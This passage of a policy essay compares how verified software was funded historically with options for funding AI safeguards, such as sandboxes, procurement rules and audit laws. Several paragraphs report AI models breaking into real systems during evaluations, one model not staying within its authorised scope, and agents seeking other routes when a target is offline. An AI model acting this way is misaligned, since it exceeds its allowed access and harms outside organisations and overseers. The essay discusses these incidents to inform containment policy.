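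The critic has a point about the mismatch. Ammann leaves out the chatbot harms that worry people most, and ARIA has since turned from gatekeepers to verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports such software, although he says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He is clearly right about refusals and filters. But if an agent has access to a network, the gate would consist of verified software, and the remaining difficulty is deciding what to let through.

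## How a high tier of AI safeguards could be funded

Governments funded high-assurance software through research grants, development contracts and purchases, while regulators made some companies pay for their own. The table compares nine cases.

| Case | Who paid | Who set the specification | Who attacked it | Who adopted it | When the money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital's VAX kernel | Digital | The Orange Book's drafters and Digital | No known outside attack | Its own developers | Digital cancelled it |
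| LOCK | The NSA and its contractor | The NSA | Testers examined the mail guard, not LOCK itself | Military mail systems, firewall buyers | The guards aged with their hardware |
| INTEGRITY-178B | Green Hills | The NSA | NSA staff | Aviation customers, among others | The US scheme withdrew the profile, but the product stayed on sale |
| seL4 | Australian and American governments | Its researchers | The HACMS red team | Carmakers, armed forces | CSIRO disbanded the team, and a university kept it going |
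| HACMS vehicles | DARPA | DARPA and its contractors | A red team under Draper | Military trials | DARPA started further programmes |
| CompCert | A French public institute | Its researchers | Academics with random programs | Airbus in a trial, licence buyers | Licence fees now help with upkeep |
| Smart-card chips | Manufacturers, who charge banks and states | The industry | Licensed laboratories | Banks, passport offices | Still funded |
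| Aircraft software | Manufacturers | Industry bodies, with regulators' agreement | Nobody, since the tests concern accidents | Airlines | Still funded |
| Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon | Amazon | No known outside attack | Amazon's cloud customers | Still funded |

In all nine cases, someone specified what the software had to do before anyone evaluated it. The cases differ most in whether outsiders attacked the result. Hired experts attacked INTEGRITY, the HACMS vehicles and the chips because a government or a group of large customers insisted on it. Digital and Amazon faced no such demand, and neither is known to have had outsiders attack its finished kernel or engine. CompCert is the exception, since academics tested it without any customer asking them to. A builder spending its own money may pay for a proof, but it seems much less likely to pay outsiders to attack its product.

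Projects also survived a loss of funding only if somebody else could take over the work. One manager's decision ended Digital's kernel project, but other sponsors could continue seL4 because its code was public. Assurance work on chips and aircraft software has never faced this problem because the makers can't sell their products without the evidence it produces.

### Grants and building programmes

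Research grants have worked best when nobody yet knew how to do the work. The researchers behind seL4 and CompCert spent years on methods that had few customers, and companies later paid to apply those methods. A grant for AI would similarly fund an open tool, such as a better verifier for neural networks or a safeguard that stays in a model's weights after someone downloads the model.

Publishing a tool doesn't ensure anyone will use it. According to the National Academies, the NSA meant to give LOCK's full documentation to major vendors so that they could profit from the work. Yet the firewall that reused LOCK's architecture came from Secure Computing, which had built LOCK and employed the people who understood it. seL4 has also depended on its creators and their former students. A funder should therefore expect to pay people to help others install the tool, and to keep paying them after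 the research looks finished.

A programme like HACMS, which funds builders and a red team to attack their work, produces a tested component. Such a programme would be premature for trained refusals, because the builders would have no specification to work from. A sandbox for testing AI agents is a better candidate, and the incidents of 2026 show who needs one.

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during tests. Somebody had mistakenly left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox that by default connects only to the interface for sending requests to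 the model. It also asks them to check this restriction before every evaluation and to let the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins.

Much of that is precise enough to specify. A public programme could pay engineers to build such a sandbox around a verified kernel, hire a red team to attack it, and give the sandbox to every evaluator. A small testing organisation could hardly afford this alone and would recover little of the cost, because an escape would mostly harm people outside the organisation.

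The sandbox would not fix a badly designed test, so Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish. Some evaluations need internet access. For those, Anthropic can only promise to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond the test's limits.

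The main risk of a building programme is ending with a demonstration nobody adopts, as might have happened with ARIA's gatekeeper. HACMS reduced this risk by having Boeing's engineers apply the tools to Boeing's own helicopter. A sandbox programme could likewise include the evaluators who would use the sandbox, and the British institute is an obvious first customer.

### Promising to buy

A government can also create demand by refusing to buy products without evidence. The "C2 by '92" policy did this fairly well, but agencies seldom insisted on the higher classes. The National Academies looked at 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989, ten of them military. Five stated no security requirements. Thirteen cited government security standards, but three of the five military requests among them did not specify an Orange Book class. The sample is small, but it supports vendors' complaints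 that government demand was unreliable.

Even a determined buyer may find that no product meets its security requirements, or that the criteria for evaluating one are unfinished. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no conforming product existed. It also adopted a secure database from Sybase that had taken five years to develop. It expected to use the database for about a year before evaluators gave any opinion on it, because the government had not finished its criteria for databases.

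Formal verification is still in a deadlock, according to a panel description for the seL4 Summit (2026). Nobody invests in the technology without a market, the market doesn't develop without a mandate, and authorities won't mandate an immature technology. An AI procurement rule would probably have to start with something vendors can nearly do already, such as isolating agents from the open internet, and then announce deadlines for stricter requirements. The rule would set a minimum standard across many products, but its value would depend on officials refusing waivers when the deadlines arrived.

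Another approach is an advance purchase commitment, in which a sponsor promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it passes a stated test. The nearest case in computer security is the STU-III, a telephone for secret conversations. The NSA had five vendors compete on designs, and three went on to make products. Those three went from contract to product in less than three years, although years of research had come first. The price of secure voice and data equipment fell from over $10,000 a unit to about $2,000.

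In 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand of the phones, most of them to lend to its contractors. A secure phone protects a call only if the person at the other end has one too, so a single company had little reason to buy first. The National Academies don't describe a binding promise to buy before the phones existed, so this is only an approximate precedent, but it does show a government using competition and then a bulk order to start a market.

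Such a commitment suits some AI safeguards much better than others. Write *F* for the cost of an attempt, *q* for a company's chance of passing the test and *P* for the payment. Ignoring other sales, an attempt is worthwhile on average only if

*q* × *P* > *F*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attempt costs $20 million. A company with an even chance of building a secure sandbox will try if the reward for success is more than $40 million. If its chance of building an unbreakable refusal is one in a hundred, the sponsor has to offer more than $2 billion. Competition also raises the reward needed. Suppose three equally matched companies compete for one reward, and there is an even chance that one of them wins it. Each then has a one-in-six chance and needs more than $120 million, because the sponsor is in effect paying for three attempts.

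A promise to buy a safeguard that meets a set standard is attractive because the sponsor pays nothing if everybody fails. But the sponsor has to define success years in advance. If the test is six weeks of attack by a known red team, a company will build its safeguard to withstand that team for six weeks. Paying in yearly instalments, for as long as the safeguard survives new attackers, would help. The sponsor should also commit the money in a way that later officials can't undo, because vendors who remember the Orange Book have reason to doubt a promise to buy.

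### Where donors could help

None of the nine cases depended on charitable donors, so they provide no direct evidence that philanthropy would work. But donors can act faster than DARPA. When CSIRO disbanded the seL4 team in 2021, the university found only enough money for six months. Klein's figures imply a cost of $250,000 per person-year, so supporting the 22 people left in January 2022 for another year would have cost $5.5 million, which several large foundations could have paid.

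Donors can also pay for tests that companies would rather not commission. The nonprofit FAR.AI's leaderboard, which put a price on attacking four companies' models, is a good example. But a donor can't make a company supply its model or fix the flaws that tests find, and a donor who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest. Donations seem best spent on open tools, published tests and bridge funding. A building programme on the scale of HACMS would need a very large donor.

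### The companies' own reasons to pay

The strongest evidence against the argument for public funding is what AI companies did in 2026. In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

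If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, they put in about 37 person-years, one and a half times the effort of the whole seL4 project. Not all of the work was on security, and it produced no proof comparable to seL4's, but it took many skilled people off other work. It also began before anyone had found the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, so it wasn't an attempt to limit the damage from them. The company says it feared that its Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers, the kind that high-assurance software is meant to withstand.

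OpenAI has given up some sales for safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

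Investors may add to the pressure. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in November, and CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that almost a third of the company's filing concerned risks. Executives who have told shareholders about a danger in such detail will find it harder to neglect, though they will also have shareholders who want growth.

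All this is good evidence against the claim that AI companies pay only for product-grade safeguards. However, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra rather than securing it, which suggests that the company would accept a large loss and still had no safeguard it trusted. More state funding would have changed that decision only if it had bought a method that OpenAI lacked, which is an argument for research and building programmes rather than for subsidies.

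The companies also protect themselves better than they protect outsiders. Anthropic's spring effort covered its computing clusters, model weights and customer data. Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An escape from such an evaluation hurts organisations that have no contract with Anthropic. The office of US Representative Casar notes in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

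Another gap concerned the filters that stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it itself in August, but nobody outside the company could have discovered it from the product.

Customers can also discourage strong safeguards. Anthropic had required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep data about their use of the model so that it could detect misuse, and The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* says this put off some business customers. Anthropic then redesigned the system so that customers will store the records in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software checks them for misuse, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the new system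 is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retained.

More than 100 customers helped with the design, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's employees will no longer review the records, though automatic detection may work just as well. The most influential buyers asked for control over their data, which is reasonable for banks with secrets to keep. However, none of these accounts describes a customer asking how long the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

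Competition limits what one company can do alone. If OpenAI withholds a model and a rival sells something similar, OpenAI loses the revenue and the public gains little. Anthropic makes the same point when it distinguishes the choices a company can make alone from the coordination needed to prevent a race to the bottom. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to pace development as soon as possible. When a company says it would welcome a rule that also binds its competitors, it is reasonable to take that as a fair description of its incentives, though a leading company might also benefit from slowing the others down.

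### What the new rules ask for

Evaluation mandates, like those for aircraft software, produce a certificate or an audit report. The Common Criteria showed that such a document is only as useful as the claims that were evaluated.

Illinois has passed the first American law that makes AI developers hire an independent auditor. The governor signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits starting a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

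Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to attack anything. The company writes its own framework, much as a Common Criteria vendor writes its own security target. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to test its safeguards. A company that promised six weeks of expert attack would have to arrange it, but one that promised only an afternoon of testing could also pass the audit, so cautious companies have a reason to promise little.

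The law improves on the Common Criteria by prohibiting the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and by prohibiting fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who will probably hope to be hired again next year.

The penalties are modest. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each, or 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because most of the listed incidents must involve death, injury or damage above $1 billion. Anthropic probably would not have had to report its three break-ins.

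Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Capitol News Illinois that she worries about the audit becoming "a security blanket". The association's members would rather have one federal law than many state ones, so she isn't a neutral critic. Her worry is still reasonable, because the payment terminals that passed an "evaluation" were defeated with a paper clip.

Congress could still override the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act, which two representatives introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. On 19 November one of them, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stronger state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. Illinois will also let developers follow a federal law instead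 of its own if the federal audits are at least as strict.

Companies saw in Colorado that a rule can be repealed before it takes effect. The state's 2024 law on AI and discrimination gave companies a legal defence if they followed a recognised framework and found and fixed their own violations, for instance through red teaming. Colorado repealed the law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) addresses clients who built a testing programme to earn that defence, and says the statute "no longer rewards it". Those clients are in much the same position as Honeywell was after Multics earned its B2 rating.

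The White House accord of 29 September is moving faster but is not binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page document. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

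The accord goes further than Illinois in one respect, because the outside auditor or evaluator is supposed to judge whether a company's controls and monitoring work, including those meant to stop its models from hacking other systems. That could involve a real attack. However, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore look for a lenient auditor, as vendors did with Common Criteria laboratories, and here no government can revoke the auditor's licence.

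The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them with simulated attacks and reduce the serious risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't set how long a safeguard must withstand attack, so the demand it creates for safeguards will depend on what the Commission accepts.

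Such details also matter in another European rule, the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027 and relies on technical standards for each kind of product. June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft, says in her seL4 Summit abstract that the draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The maker of a formally verified kernel would still have had to pay for weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors that the proof had already ruled out. She proposed three additions that recognise formal verification, and the drafters accepted them, though the standard isn't final. Andronick has a commercial interest in the change, but she identified a real mistake. The drafters of a standard for AI sandboxes could make the same mistake by requiring a checklist from a company that already has a proof.

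### Who gets to look inside

Anyone can inspect seL4 and its proofs, and the HACMS red team had the vehicles' source code. Outsiders have much less access to most leading AI models. The developers run these models on their own computers and keep the details of the models' filters secret.

Government testers already get access to some AI systems through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the two governments' teams "materially improved the security of our systems". This is useful testimony because the company had to fix what the teams found. But the company can end the arrangement, and developers with weak safeguards have the most reason never to start one.

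A public funder can avoid part of the problem by paying for safeguards that sit outside the model, such as a sandbox, which engineers can build and attack without seeing any weights. For safeguards inside the model, researchers can work on open-weight models, but they would still have to show that their results carry over to a larger model they can't examine.

The funder could also make access a condition of its money, but AI companies have plenty of their own and can decline. A legal requirement would be harder to refuse. Illinois gives auditors a right to all the materials they reasonably need, and lets developers protect their secrets by making the auditors work on site and restricting what they copy. A red team could examine the source code and weights under the same conditions.
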